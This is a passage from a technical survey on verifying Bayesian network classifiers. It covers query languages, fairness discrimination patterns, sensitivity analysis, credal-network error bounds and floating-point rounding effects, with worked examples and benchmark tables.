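Nicoletti and colleagues calculate probabilities directly from the network instead of compiling its decisions. The first version of their paper defined the BayesL language, and a revised version added an algorithm, a tool and experiments. Users state properties in terms of the network's own variables, without first translating the network into a Markov chain as some other methods do. The basic statements are comparisons such as "the grade is above low", which users can combine with "and", "or" and "not". The language has three layers:

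- The first layer calculates values, such as the probability of one statement given another. It can also find the most probable values of selected variables (a MAP query) or of all the variables not fixed by the evidence (an MPE query).
- The second layer compares probabilities with thresholds and combines the results, as in "this probability is at least 0.8 and that one is below 0.4".
- The third layer concerns only the graph, and can check whether its arrows guarantee that two variables are independent once certain others are known.

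Users can also change an entry in a probability table for a single query. The tool then multiplies the other entries in that row by (1 − new value) / (1 − old value) so that the row still sums to 1.

The paper's worked example uses a network with a student's intelligence, the difficulty of a course, the grade, a score on the SAT admissions test and a recommendation letter. The formula first raises to 0.9 the probability that an intelligent student gets a high grade in a difficult course. It then requires that the probability of a strong letter, given a grade above low and a good SAT score, be at least 0.7, and that intelligence and the letter be independent given the grade. The algorithm takes the formula apart:

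1. It changes the relevant row of the grade table from 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to 0.9, 0.06 and 0.04.
2. It adds a node for each basic statement. The node for "the grade is above low" is a child of the grade, and its table contains only zeros and ones.
3. It adds a node for the combined evidence, which is true exactly when the nodes for the grade and the SAT score are both true.
4. It runs a standard inference program on the enlarged network to calculate the probability of a strong letter given that the evidence node is true. The paper gives the result as about 0.81, which is above 0.7.
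5. It checks the graph and finds that intelligence can influence the letter only through the grade, so the independence condition holds too.

The extra nodes let the tool answer complicated queries with existing inference programs, which normally accept only simple evidence such as "the grade is high".

Nicoletti and colleagues tested 63 properties on seven networks, using a laptop with 8 gigabytes of memory available. They ran both variable elimination, which is an exact method, and random sampling.

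| Network | Variables | Properties | Longest successful run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student grades | 5 | 9 | under 1 second |
| Car insurance | 27 | 25 | 4 seconds |
| win95pts | 76 | 11 | 6 seconds |
| Andes | 223 | 3 | 23 seconds |
| Pig breeding | 441 | 8 | 70 seconds |
| Genetic linkage | 724 | 3 | 85 seconds |
| MUNIN (nerve and muscle disease) | 1,041 | 4 | 152 seconds |

The type of query mattered more than the size of the network. In MUNIN, calculating the probability of a moderate disorder given a severe finding took less than a second. A MAP query for the most probable pathology and type of disorder took 152 seconds with the exact method. An MPE query, which has to assign a value to every remaining variable, ran out of memory after 483 seconds. (The answers in the paper's text don't always match the tool's output. The text gives the probability of the severe finding in MUNIN as 0.1,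 for instance, while the tool returned 0.01.)

A threshold formula in BayesL checks a probability given one set of evidence, averaging over the variables that the evidence leaves unspecified. In the film network, P(C = 1 | F = 1) is 0.611, so the formula "P(C = 1 | F = 1) is at least 0.6" is true. But five of the eight instances with F = 1 have posteriors below 0.6, and the classifier labels one of them "no", with a posterior of 0.472. Checking the bound for every instance would require a separate formula for each combination of the other features, or a diagram compiled with a threshold of 0.6.

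A MAP query finds the most probable feature values, not those with the most extreme posterior, so it doesn't solve this problem. Among films with C = 0, the most probable combination is A = G = 1 and F = M = 0, which has a posterior of 0.4. The lowest posterior, 0.25, occurs when all four features are 0.

The sampling mode provides only statistical assurance, even for a single body of evidence. It draws complete cases at random from the network and discards those that contradict the evidence. The experiments used ten million cases per query. If the evidence has a probability of 1%, about 100,000 cases remain, and an estimate near 0.5 has a standard error of 0.0016. The standard error rises to about 0.16 if the evidence has a probability of one in a million, because only about ten cases remain. A complete instance of 24 binary features has an average probability of one in 17 million, so the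 sample may not contain a single matching case.

### How far a sensitive feature can move the posterior

Some useful guarantees limit the influence of one feature rather than the size of the posterior. Choi, Farnadi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Fair Naive Bayes Classifiers by Discovering and Eliminating Discrimination Patterns*, consider a person who reveals a sensitive attribute, such as their sex or race. They measure how much this changes the posterior:

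Δ(x, y) = P(C = 1 | x, y) − P(C = 1 | y)

Here x gives the values of one or more sensitive features, and y gives the values of any other features the classifier observes. If Δ is above δ or below −δ for a chosen limit δ, then x and y form a discrimination pattern. A classifier with no such patterns is δ-fair.

The definition covers partial observations because a Bayesian network can classify people with incomplete records by summing over the missing features. Checking only complete records can miss a violation. In the paper's example, a naive Bayes classifier has one sensitive feature and two others, and δ is 0.2. Revealing the sensitive feature changes the posterior by at most 0.109 if nothing else is known and 0.167 if both other features are known. If only one of them is known, it can change the posterior by 0.225, which exceeds δ.

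The number of possible patterns grows exponentially with the number of features, so Choi and colleagues need a bound that covers many of them at once. Because naive Bayes treats the features as independent given the class, the other observations y affect Δ only through γ, the posterior before the person reveals the sensitive values:

Δ = αγ / (αγ + β(1 − γ)) − γ, where α = P(x | C = 1) and β = P(x | C = 0)

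Feature A in the film network is also independent of the other features given the class, so the formula applies to it. For A = 0, α is 0.3 and β is 0.4, and the lowest Δ for any γ from 0 to 1 is −0.072, at γ = 0.536. For A = 1, the highest Δ is 0.039. These two calculations prove that revealing A never moves the posterior by more than 0.072, whichever of the other features are known. Checking each case separately would take 54 calculations, since A has two values and each of the other three features can be 0, 1 or unknown.

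The search algorithm uses this kind of bound to do branch and bound. It builds up x and y one feature at a time, and at each step it calculates Δ for the current pattern and a single upper bound on Δ for all patterns that add more features to it. If the bound is no greater than δ, the algorithm skips those patterns. The bound is quick to calculate because, in naive Bayes, choosing the most extreme value of each remaining feature separately gives the most extreme posterior.

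Finding the pattern with the largest Δ is enough to determine whether a classifier is δ-fair, because the classifier is δ-fair if that Δ doesn't exceed δ. Choi and colleagues tested the search on classifiers trained on three data sets common in fairness research.

| Data set | Sensitive features | Other features | Possible patterns | Share examined to find the largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 4 | 3 | 15,000 | 0.8% |
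| Adult (income) | 4 | 9 | 11 million | 0.025% |
| German credit | 4 | 16 | 23 billion | 0.0000075% |

For German credit, the search had to examine only about 1,700 patterns.

The pattern that changes the posterior most may match too few people to be the most important. In the COMPAS classifier, that pattern changes the posterior by 0.42 but matches only 0.02% of people, who are white, married women over 30 with a particular legal status. Choi and colleagues therefore also rank patterns by how much the network's distribution would have to change to remove them, which gives more weight to common patterns. The top pattern in that ranking involves married people over 30, changes the posterior by 0.19, and matches 3.3% of people. Finding it took more work because the search had to examine 39% of the possible patterns at δ = 0.1.

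They also used the patterns to retrain the classifiers, much as Stepka and colleagues hoped to use counterexamples. They added each pattern as a constraint on the probability tables, rather than adding artificial records to the data, then refitted the tables and searched for new patterns until none remained. With δ = 0.1, the original COMPAS classifier had 2,695 patterns, and three constraints removed them all. On the other data sets, between a few dozen and a few thousand constraints removed more than a million patterns.

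Accuracy fell only slightly on COMPAS, from 88.0% to 87.9%, and rose from 81.1% to 82.7% on Adult and from 69.0% to 69.6% on German credit. Repairing the training data instead worked less well. On Adult, 605 patterns remained at a repair strength of 0.99, and at full strength accuracy fell to 32.5%.

The limit δ applies to how far revealing a sensitive feature can move the posterior. Two people who differ only in that feature can have posteriors more than δ apart. Each posterior may be up to δ from P(C = 1 | y), but on opposite sides, so the difference can approach 2δ. (The paper gives the limit on this difference as δ.) For example, a film with all four features equal to 1 has a posterior of 0.673, and changing A to 0 lowers it to 0.569. The difference of 0.104 is larger than the 0.072 by which revealing A can move the posterior.

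Choi and colleagues add that fairness between whole groups depends on how common each combination of features is. This fairness is guaranteed only for the network's own distribution, which may differ from a real population's.

### Robustness to private features

In *On the Correlation Between Individual Fairness and Predictive Accuracy in Probabilistic Models*, Antonucci, Rossetto and Duvnjak (2025) keep a person's public features fixed, try every combination of the private ones, and measure the largest change in the posterior. For the film with all four features equal to 1, this change is 0.104 if A is the only private feature. If G is private too, it is 0.148, because changing both features to 0 lowers the posterior to 0.525.

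Trying every combination takes time exponential in the number of private features. A faster method uses the fact that in a network without hidden variables, the odds of the class are a product of ratios, one from the class's own table and one from the table of each of its children. Finding the private values that maximize this product is the same kind of problem as an MPE query, but with ratios in place of probabilities, so it gives the most extreme posterior rather than the most probable combination of features. Running the method once for the maximum and once for the minimum gives the largest change. The speedup was small in the main experiments, which had at most three private features, but it grew when Antonucci and colleagues treated more features as private.

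They trained networks on 14 data sets, using ten splits into training and test data for each. In eight data sets, the private features were irrelevant in all ten networks once the other features were known, so changing them never affected the posterior. This was true for some of the splits in four other data sets, and for none in the remaining two, Adult and a larger set of census records.

Where private features did matter, the classifiers were less accurate on people whose posteriors depended more on those features. Brier scores, here the squared difference between 1 and the probability given to the correct class, were also worse for these people. For the eight data sets without any such dependence, Antonucci and colleagues retrained the networks with arrows from the class to every feature. The same trend appeared, though it was weaker where the networks predicted poorly.

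Part of this correlation may follow from arithmetic. Changing A from 1 to 0 in the film network always divides the odds by 1.56, which would lower a posterior of 0.5 to 0.39 but a posterior of 0.99 only to 0.984. Confident predictions therefore move less, and if the classifier is good, they are also more often correct. Comparing people with similar posteriors would show whether sensitivity to private features predicts errors beyond what the classifier's confidence predicts.

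Antonucci and colleagues suggest using an ordinary classifier for people whose posteriors are robust and a fairness-constrained one for the rest. Their results are exact but cover one person at a time, so this would require calculating robustness for each new case. Proving a guarantee for everyone would also require searching over the public features.

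## Guarantees when the network's numbers are uncertain

All the proofs so far hold for one exact set of tables. "No film with F = 0 gets a yes" is a theorem about fifteen numbers that someone estimated from data or obtained from an expert, and it might be false if those numbers were slightly different. A more useful guarantee covers a range of values for each number.

The uncertainty can matter in two ways. Sensitivity analysis checks whether the classifier would decide differently if its own tables changed. But a classifier already in use has fixed tables, and users may instead need to know how often it will be wrong if the real probabilities differ from the estimates. Credal networks, which allow each probability a set of values, can be used to assess this.

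### Moving one table entry

Let t be the film network's probability that N1 = 1 given C = 1, which is 0.9 in the table. Each term in the joint distribution contains t or 1 − t at most once, so P(C = 1, x) and P(x) are both linear functions of t. The posterior is therefore a ratio of two linear functions, called the sensitivity function. For the film with A = G = F = M = 1, it is

P(C = 1 | x) = (0.08260t + 0.04025) / (0.08260t + 0.09599)

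This expression equals 0.673 at t = 0.9, as before, and 0.5 at t = 0.188. The entry could therefore fall from 0.9 to 0.188 before the answer changed from yes to no.

A ratio of this form either only rises or only falls as t increases, so each instance crosses the threshold at most once. Bolt and Renooij prove a similar result in *Robustness of Multi-dimensional Bayesian Network Classifiers* for classifiers that predict several class variables together. As one entry moves in one direction, the most likely combination of classes changes at most once.

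They also give short formulas for the entry value at which the change happens. If the entry belongs to a feature's table and matches the instance, it multiplies the probability of the classes it is conditioned on and doesn't affect the others. In their example, the most likely combination has a posterior of 0.482. One entry, currently 0.1, multiplies the probability of a rival combination with a posterior of 0.321, so the two tie when the entry reaches 0.1 × 0.482 / 0.321 = 0.15. Another entry, also 0.1, does the same for a weaker rival with a posterior of 0.143, and can rise to 0.34 before that rival ties.

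These ranges apply to one instance. To protect the whole decision function, an entry has to stay within the ranges for all instances. For the film classifier, that leaves the following room:

| Table entry | Value | Range that keeps all 16 decisions |
|---|---|---|
| P(C = 1) | 0.5 | 0.476 to 0.516 |
| P(A = 1) if C = 1 | 0.7 | 0.664 to 0.727 |
| P(N1 = 1) if C = 1 | 0.9 | 0.734 to 1 |

The prior can change the least before a classification changes, because it shifts every posterior and several are close to 0.5. With 24 binary features, there would be 17 million ranges to combine, one for each possible input. For the prior of a naive Bayes classifier, the equivalence interval of the diagram's starting node directly gives the range in which no classification changes.

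### Several entries at once

The ranges in this table are not safe to combine. Lowering P(N1 = 1) for C = 1 from 0.9 to 0.8 alone changes no decision, and neither does raising P(A = 1) for C = 1 from 0.7 to 0.72 alone. Making both changes reverses three decisions. The film with A = G = M = 1 and F = 0 now gets a yes, and the two films with F = 1, A = 0 and exactly one of G and M equal to 1 get a no.

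Chan and Darwiche (2004), in *Sensitivity Analysis in Bayesian Networks*, showed how to analyze changes to several entries at once. If the entries are in the same table, their changes are never multiplied together, so the condition "the posterior is at least T" becomes a single linear inequality. The acceptable changes lie on one side of a line or, with more entries, a plane. Finding the inequality takes about as much computation as calculating one probability in the network.

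In one example, a blood test for pregnancy is positive, a urine test is negative, and the probability of pregnancy is 90%. The user wants a blood test good enough to raise this to 95%. The current test has a false positive rate of 10% and a false negative rate of 30%, and the changes in these rates must satisfy

−0.1061 × (change in false positives) − 0.0076 × (change in false negatives) ≥ 0.0053

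(The paper prints the symbol for false negatives in both terms.) Halving the false positive rate to 5% is enough. Eliminating false negatives contributes only 0.0023, which is not enough. A test with 5.8% false positives and 19.1% false negatives would also be enough.

Entries in different tables can multiply each other, so the boundary becomes curved and the amount of computation grows with the size of each additional table. In a fire alarm network, the probability of fire is 5.2% when people are leaving a building but there is no smoke. To reduce it to 2.5%, the user could lower the prior probability of fire from 1% to 0.47% or raise that of tampering from 2% to 4.39%. Changing both requires smaller adjustments, to 0.61% for fire and 2.56% for tampering.

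Checking entries one at a time can also make a relevant table seem irrelevant. In the same network, changing several entries in the alarm's table together can lower the probability of tampering, given smoke and people leaving, from 2.87% to 1%, but changing any single entry in that table cannot.

Chan and Darwiche compare such changes using a distance D between the old and new distributions. Its main advantage is that no event's odds, given any evidence, can change by more than a factor of e^D. If only one table changes, D is the largest change in the log odds of any of its entries.

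For example, lowering t from 0.9 to 0.85 reduces its odds from 9 to 5.67, a factor of 1.59. The film with all four features equal to 1 has posterior odds of 2.06, so these can't fall below 1.29 and its answer remains yes. This proof takes one division, but it is very conservative, since the answer would stay yes until t fell to 0.188.

For naive Bayes, robustness can be computed exactly even if all the tables change at once. *Local Robustness Quantification for Naive Bayes Classifiers and Generative Forests* defines the robustness of a prediction as the size δ of the smallest change to the tables that could alter the prediction. Because naive Bayes has separate tables for different classes, the worst case combines the lowest allowed probability of every observed feature value under the predicted class with the highest under its rival.

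The naive Bayes version of the film classifier gives the all-ones film odds of 2.73 in favour of yes. If every probability, including the prior, may be wrong by up to δ, the worst case still favours yes at δ = 0.056, by 0.0576 to 0.0575, but favours no at δ = 0.057. Changing the decision through P(A = 1 | C = 1) alone would take a much larger error, since that entry could fall from 0.7 to 0.26 and the answer would still be yes.

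Detavernier and De Bock tested whether fragile predictions are also less accurate. On 11 data sets, they set aside the least robust predictions and measured accuracy on the rest. With one of their three ways of measuring changes, naive Bayes was right on 82.2% of the remaining cases after they set aside 10%, and on 91.6% after they set aside 75%. Some measures of uncertainty that require retraining the classifier many times did about equally well. Robust predictions tended to be right more often across many cases, but a robust prediction can still be wrong.

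A credal classifier applies the same idea by returning every class that some allowed set of tables would predict. When it returns more than one class, the case can go to a human. *Efficient Credal Prediction through Decalibration* (2026) computes lower and upper class probabilities for classifiers that have already been trained. Computing the upper bound is a convex problem, which standard solvers handle reliably, but computing the lower bound generally is not. In the one-dimensional version used in the experiments, evaluating the two ends of an interval gives both bounds exactly.

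### Regions of safe values

A program can find which parameter values satisfy a constraint, instead of testing particular changes. *Fine-Tuning the Odds in Bayesian Networks* (Salmani and Katoen, 2021) does this by translating the network into a parametric Markov chain. A Markov chain is a set of states with a probability for each move from one state to another. In a parametric chain, some of these probabilities are symbols, such as p or 1 − p.

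The translation orders the variables so that parents come before their children. Each step through the chain fixes the value of the next variable, with the probability from its table. A state stores a variable's value only while it is still needed, which keeps the number of states down. Moves that contradict the evidence lead back to the start, which amounts to discarding the case and drawing another. The probability of eventually finishing in a state where the hypothesis is true therefore equals the hypothesis's posterior probability.

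Their example is a cow with two negative pregnancy tests, which has a probability of about 0.45 of being pregnant all the same. The farmer wants better tests that bring this below 0.2. Let p and q be the tests' false negative rates, currently 0.36 and 0.27. With a prior of 0.87, the posterior is

0.87pq / (0.87pq + 0.1038)

This is at most 0.2 exactly when pq is at most 0.0298. Improving one test alone would mean reducing p to 0.110 or q to 0.083. Reducing p to 0.199 and q to 0.149 would also work.

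For larger networks, such a formula can become enormous, and the solver uses parameter lifting instead. It takes a rectangle of parameter values and finds a lower and an upper bound on the probability over the whole rectangle. To do so, it treats every occurrence of a parameter as a separate parameter and considers only the ends of each interval. There are three possible results:

- The constraint holds throughout the rectangle, and the solver accepts it.
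- The constraint fails throughout, and the solver rejects it.
- The bounds don't settle the question, and the solver splits the rectangle into smaller ones.

For the cow, the solver accepts the rectangle with p from 0.1 to 0.2 and q from 0.05 to 0.1, because pq is at most 0.02. It rejects the one with p from 0.3 to 0.4 and q from 0.2 to 0.3, where pq is at least 0.06. If both rates range from 0.1 to 0.2, pq can be anywhere from 0.01 to 0.04, so the solver has to split the rectangle. It continues until the undecided rectangles cover a small enough share of the total area, for instance 1%.

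Accepting a rectangle proves the constraint for every network whose parameters lie in it. If the rectangle contains all the values the developer considers possible, the constraint holds whichever of those values are the true ones. Treating repeated parameters as separate can only widen the bounds, so it may leave a rectangle undecided but never leads to a false proof.

Salmani and Katoen built a tool on the model checker Storm that computed sensitivity functions with up to 380 parameters. A related tool found values that satisfied a constraint in networks with up to 853 parameters. Mapping a region of parameter values is much harder. In their example, the alarm network, two parameters appear in 26 rows of three tables, and the solver classified 99% of the area. Earlier tools accepted only one or two parameters, or parameters from a single table. *Parameter Synthesis in Markov Models* (2022),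 a survey, calls the new methods a significant improvement. It adds that checking a region takes much less computation if the probability is known to move in one direction as a parameter rises.

Salmani and Katoen (2023), in *Finding an ε-Close Minimal Variation of Parameters in Bayesian Networks*, used the same solver to search for the smallest change that meets a constraint. The search was practical for up to about eight parameters, because the number of rectangles grows exponentially with the number of parameters. With eight parameters in the alarm network, the solver took four to ten minutes to classify only 20% of the space. It took two seconds to show that no values could satisfy a much stricter constraint, because it rejected the whole space in one step. A guarantee that holds by a wide margin should be similarly quick to prove. *Generalized Parameter Lifting* (2025) refines the bounds,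 which should leave fewer rectangles to split.

Each of these results, like a BayesL formula, applies to only one set of evidence, so covering every input to a classifier with 24 binary features would take millions of checks.

### Bounding the probability of error

Many users care more about how often the classifier will be wrong than about individual posteriors. The error rate depends on the true probabilities, which nobody knows exactly, so the best available guarantee is a bound on it that holds for all plausible values of those probabilities.

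A credal network expresses this uncertainty by replacing the single distribution in each table row with a set of distributions, called a credal set. It represents every Bayesian network whose rows come from these sets. The sets are often defined by intervals. *Towards Privacy-Aware Bayesian Networks* (2025) describes another option, ε-contamination, where a share ε of each row may come from any other distribution. With ε = 0.1, an entry of 0.7 can be anything from 0.63 to 0.73.

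Calculating with a credal network means finding the lowest and highest values of a probability over all the networks it represents. If every row is an interval for a binary variable, these extremes occur at the ends of the intervals. The film network has fifteen numbers, so replacing each with an interval gives 32,768 combinations of ends. Sangalli, Krak and De Campos (2025) point out in *Towards conservative inference in credal networks using belief functions* that the problem is NP-hard even for polytrees, and for trees once there is evidence.

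Wijk, Wang and Kwiatkowska (2022), in *Robustness Guarantees for Credal Bayesian Networks via Constraint Relaxation over Probabilistic Circuits*, avoid this difficulty by settling for an upper bound. Their method uses an arithmetic circuit, a graph of additions and multiplications that computes probabilities from the table entries. Like a decision diagram, it shares repeated parts. The method has four steps:

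1. Take a credal network that models the environment, including the true class, and add the classifier's decision as a new variable. Its parents are the features, and its table contains only zeros and ones.
2. Compile the enlarged network into an arithmetic circuit that branches on parents before their children. At each addition node, the values of the relevant parents are then already fixed, so the node corresponds to one table row.
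3. Move the table entries onto the branches of the addition nodes as weights, and give each node the credal set of its row.
4. Select the event of interest, such as "the decision is wrong", and work from the bottom of the circuit up. At each addition node, choose the weights in its credal set that give the highest value.

The same table row can appear at several addition nodes. In any real network, the row has the same values everywhere, but step 4 lets each node choose them separately. With this relaxation, the calculation takes time proportional to the size of the circuit if the credal sets are simple. The result is still sound because the separate choices include every choice a real network could make, so it can be too high but never too low.

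The classifier in step 1 need not be a Bayesian network, since the model uses only its decision function. The method extends earlier work on causal interventions by Wang, Lyle and Kwiatkowska (2021), in which each table was either known exactly or could change without limit. Wijk and colleagues also allow anything in between, such as an interval around an estimate.

### A treatment rule, worked through

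One example is a fictional disease with three strains, of which only the third is severe. Doctors can't observe the strain, but they can see whether a patient has symptoms (V = 1) and whether a test is positive (R = 1). They give an expensive treatment when R = V.

| Strain | Share of patients | P(R = 1) | P(V = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| s₁, mild | any | 0.95 | 0.1 to 0.3 |
| s₂, mild | any | 0.05 | 0.7 to 0.9 |
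| s₃, severe | below 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 to 0.8 |

The event to bound is that a patient has the severe strain and gets no treatment. The circuit branches first on the strain, then on the test and then on symptoms, so two addition nodes share the row for symptoms given s₃:

- If the test is positive, the rule denies treatment to patients without symptoms. The worst case is a 0.4 chance of symptoms, which leaves 0.6 without treatment.
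- If the test is negative, the rule denies treatment to patients with symptoms. The worst case is a 0.8 chance of symptoms, which leaves 0.8 without treatment.

Each test result has a probability of 0.5, so the average is 0.7. Multiplying this average by the largest share of severe cases, 0.1, gives a bound of 0.07.

But the chance of symptoms can't be both 0.4 and 0.8. Call it v. In the network, symptoms and test result are independent given the strain, so the probability that a severe patient gets no treatment is

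0.5 × (1 − v) + 0.5 × v = 0.5

The uncertain number cancels, and the exact maximum is 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. The relaxation misses this because the number cancels only when both branches use the same v.

Branching on symptoms before the test would give 0.05 directly. The circuit would then have only one node for symptoms given s₃, and although the row for the test would appear twice, it has no uncertainty. Splitting the interval for v, as parameter lifting does, would also help. Halving it lowers the bound to 0.06 for each half, and quartering it lowers the bound to 0.055.

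The bound covers all patients, and it is low mainly because the severe strain is rare. The rule leaves half of the severe patients untreated whatever v is, which is no better than tossing a coin. It can also unnecessarily treat up to 32% of patients with either mild strain. The worst-case probability of any wrong decision is therefore 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.32 = 0.338, so a rule can be poor even when the bound on one kind of error is low.

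### How tight the bounds are

Wijk and colleagues tested their method on CREPO, a benchmark of 960 queries about 377 small and medium-sized credal networks. An exact method solved 768 of the queries and ran out of its 16 gigabytes of memory on the other 192. They also tested their method on hepar2, a network with 70 variables, and allowed errors of 0.1 in all its parameters. The table shows average results, and the times exclude compilation.

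| Benchmark | Exact method | Upper bound, one order | Best upper bound from 30 orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| CREPO, 768 queries | 626 ms | 0.0018 too high, 2 ms | 0.0015 too high, 209 ms |
| CREPO, 192 harder queries | out of memory | 0.022 above the best of 30, 2 ms | 231 ms |
| hepar2, 100 queries | out of memory | 4 seconds | out of memory |

Compilation added 6 milliseconds for a CREPO query with one variable order and almost five minutes for hepar2. On the 768 queries with known answers, the bound was nearly exact and took a small fraction of the time. The variable order mattered more on the harder queries.

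However, only the hepar2 queries included a decision function, and their exact answers are unknown. To see how far off the upper bound might be, Wijk and colleagues searched the credal sets for networks that made the event as likely as possible. Each network gives a lower bound on the maximum. On hepar2 the two bounds were 0.092 apart on average, a fairly wide gap, and the true maximum could be almost anywhere in it. Decision functions may be harder to bound tightly, perhaps for the same reason as the treatment rule. The bound there was loose because the rule compares two features, so the worst value of v in one branch was the best in the other.

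Other fast methods have the same problem, and some are sound only under extra conditions. Sangalli and colleagues tried belief functions, which assign probability to sets of values as well as single values. In one of their examples, a plausible translation of the intervals into belief functions gave a lower bound of 0.54 when the true minimum was 0.52. They found a translation that provably avoids such errors for a network with one arrow, but concluded that its intervals are often too wide to be practical.

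If a bound is too high to be useful, a developer might try to make the model less sensitive. In *PeTeR*, Ciotinga, Dai and Choi (2026) retrain probabilistic circuits, the family that includes the circuits above, without the original data. Their method alternates between searching for the nearby distribution that the model fits worst and adjusting the model to fit it better. On one data set, they changed one value in every test case to worsen the fit as much as possible. Retraining raised the average log-likelihood of these cases (higher means a better fit) from −11.26 to −9.31, but lowered that of unaltered cases from −6.09 to −6.79. These test results measure how well a model fits data, and the training relies on sampling and gradual adjustment, so they provide no bound on a classifier's errors.

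### When the graph or the intervals are wrong

Every bound in this section assumes that the graph is right and that the true parameters lie in the chosen sets. If 20% of patients had the severe strain, rather than the assumed maximum of 10%, the treatment rule would leave 10% of all patients severely ill and untreated, and the bound of 0.07 would be false. The calculation can't detect this error because the 10% limit is one of its inputs. Wider sets are more likely to contain the true parameters but give weaker bounds. A later section discusses the statistical questions involved in choosing the sets from data.

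Errors in the graph are harder to allow for, since an interval around a table entry can't represent a missing arrow. The relaxation happens to give some protection, because Wijk and colleagues prove that its bound is the exact maximum for a network with extra arrows from each variable to every later one in the chosen order. For the treatment rule, 0.07 therefore remains valid if symptoms depend on the test result as well as the strain, as long as the chance of symptoms in severe patients stays between 0.4 and 0.8 for both results. The tighter figure of 0.05 could be wrong in that case.

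Stronger dependence breaks both. Suppose severe patients had symptoms exactly when their test was negative. Half of them would have symptoms, which is within the interval of 0.4 to 0.8, and half would test positive, as in the table. Yet the rule would deny treatment to all of them, up to 10% of all patients. Data on symptoms and tests collected separately would not reveal this dependence, so checking the graph requires records of both for the same patients.

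## Errors in arithmetic and in the verification software

The proofs so far treat the classifier as a mathematical function. The program that a bank or hospital runs works with rounded numbers, and the programs that produced the proof may have faults of their own. If the running program and the verified function disagree on even one instance, a property proved for all instances may fail on that one. Errors can enter at every step between the probability tables and the running program:

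| Step | Example of an error |
|---|---|
| Tables | A file stores 1/3 as 0.333 |
| Inference | Rounding moves a posterior across the threshold |
| Compilation | The compiler merges two partial instances that need different decisions |
| Encoding | A wrong clause excludes some instances, including counterexamples |
| Solver | A bug produces the answer "unsatisfiable" for a satisfiable formula |
| Deployment | The running program requires a posterior above the threshold instead of at or above it, or numbers the feature values differently |

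### Ties at the threshold

Rounding matters most when a posterior equals the threshold exactly. Suppose the film classifier has a threshold of 0.4, and take the film with A = G = 1 and F = M = 0. Its joint probability is 0.042 with C = 1 and 0.063 with C = 0, so the posterior for C = 1 is exactly 0.4 and the correct answer is yes.

Most programs store numbers in double precision, a binary format with 53 significant bits. The nearest number to 2/5 that this format can store is about 0.40000000000000002. A program that calculates the posterior exactly but compares it with this stored threshold therefore outputs no. If the program also rounds the posterior, the answer can depend on the order of the calculation. For example, adding 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 in double precision gives 0.6000000000000001 from left to right and 0.6 from right to left. Two programs that use the same tables and number format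 can therefore disagree on this film.

In a compiler, a rounding error can affect more than one path. Take a naive Bayes classifier with three binary features, prior odds of 1 and a threshold of 0.5. The likelihood ratios are 3 and 1/3 for each of the first two features, and 9 and 1/9 for the last. Two instances are exact ties:

- (1,1,0) has final odds of 3 × 3 × 1/9 = 1.
- (0,0,1) has final odds of 1/3 × 1/3 × 9 = 1.

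Both should get a yes, so the decision function is "X₃ or (X₁ and X₂)".

If the compiler rounds every result to three decimal places, the running odds after X₁ = X₂ = 1 are still 9, but X₃ = 0 then gives 9 × 0.111 = 0.999, which the compiler treats as a no. It therefore builds a node that tests X₃. The exact equivalence interval for this node, [1/9, 9), excludes 9, but rounding raises the upper end to 1/0.111 = 9.009, so 9 falls inside. The running odds for the other three combinations of X₁ and X₂ also lie in the rounded interval, so all four paths share the node and the diagram shrinks to a single test of X₃. The check for irrelevant features would then give a false proof that X₁ and X₂ never affect the decision.

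A running program that simply multiplies the same rounded ratios computes a different function again, because it gets 0.111 × 9 = 0.999 for (0,0,1):

| Instance | Exact decision | Diagram built with rounding | Program that multiplies rounded ratios |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1,0) | yes | no | no |
| (0,0,1) | yes | yes | no |
| the other six | same | same | same |

Errors in double precision are far smaller, but any error can change the classification of an instance that exactly ties with the threshold. It also matters whether an interval includes its endpoints. Chan and Darwiche exclude the upper end, where an instance reaches the threshold and changes to yes, but Darwiche later printed their interval for the pregnancy prior with both ends included. The original algorithm adds logarithms, most of which are irrational, so a program that has to recognise exact ties should multiply the odds as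 fractions instead.

### Bounding the rounding error

When there are no ties, a bound on the rounding error can prove that rounding changes no decision. *ProbLP* (Shah and Meert, 2021) gives the example of a phone app that reports an activity if its probability is above 0.60. If the calculation is accurate to within 0.01, only posteriors between 0.59 and 0.61 can lead to a wrong decision. The film classifier's usual threshold is 0.5, and the posterior closest to it is 0.483, so an error of 0.01 cannot change any of the sixteen decisions.

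ProbLP designs low-precision hardware for arithmetic circuits. In floating-point arithmetic, each rounding multiplies a number by a factor between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. The tool counts these factors from the bottom of the circuit up:

- A table entry has a count of 1.
- An addition has the larger of its two inputs' counts, plus 1.
- A multiplication has the sum of its inputs' counts, plus 1.

If the count at the top is c, the relative error is at most about cε. A posterior is one such result divided by another. The paper's bound for this division uses the numerator's count minus the denominator's, which assumes that the errors must cancel. In the worst case the numerator is too high and the denominator too low, so the counts add up, and a safe bound can be about twice the printed one. One extra bit of precision halves ε and makes up for the difference.

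For a naive Bayes classifier that recognises activities from phone sensors, the tool chose 14 bits for the fractional part of each number to keep the error in the posterior within 0.01. The largest error on the test data was 0.00026. For the alarm network it chose 13 bits, and the largest relative error in 1,000 sampled cases was 0.00028. Both errors are far below the limit, even allowing for the mistake in the bound. *Efficient and Robust Machine Learning for Real-World Systems* (2018) reports that even large cuts in the precision of the tables hardly reduce accuracy. This is weaker evidence for verification, because two classifiers with the same accuracy can make different decisions.

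In *Numerical Considerations in Weighted Model Counting*, Bryant (2025) studies a common way to calculate probabilities in Bayesian networks, which is to add the weights of all the solutions of a Boolean formula. For circuits that branch on one variable at a time and have no negative weights, he proves that the relative error is at most (4n − 2)ε, where n is the number of variables and ε is about 10⁻¹⁶ in double precision. The factor is about 7n if the program has to rescale the weights first. The bound doesn't depend on the number of operations, which can run into billions, because the branches of a multiplication never share a variable. With 1,000 variables, the error is below one part in a trillion.

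The bound assumes that no number is too large or too small for the format. Double precision failed for this reason in 628 of Bryant's 1,000 test runs with random weights, and in 209 of them the result became zero. A classifier with many features could likewise end up dividing zero by zero. Storing a larger exponent with each number solved the problem and took 7% longer.

The bound does not cover subtraction either. Zhang and Darwiche's compiler relies on the signs of differences between probabilities, and when two probabilities are nearly equal, their computed difference can have the wrong sign even if each is accurate to twelve digits.

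Compiling the classifier twice, with thresholds T − e and T + e for some small e, shows whether rounding could change a decision. If the two diagrams are identical, no posterior lies between the thresholds, and any program with an error smaller than e makes the same decisions as the exact classifier. If the diagrams differ, the instances on which they disagree are the ones to test in the running program or send to a human. The choice of e also has to allow for rounding in the compiler.

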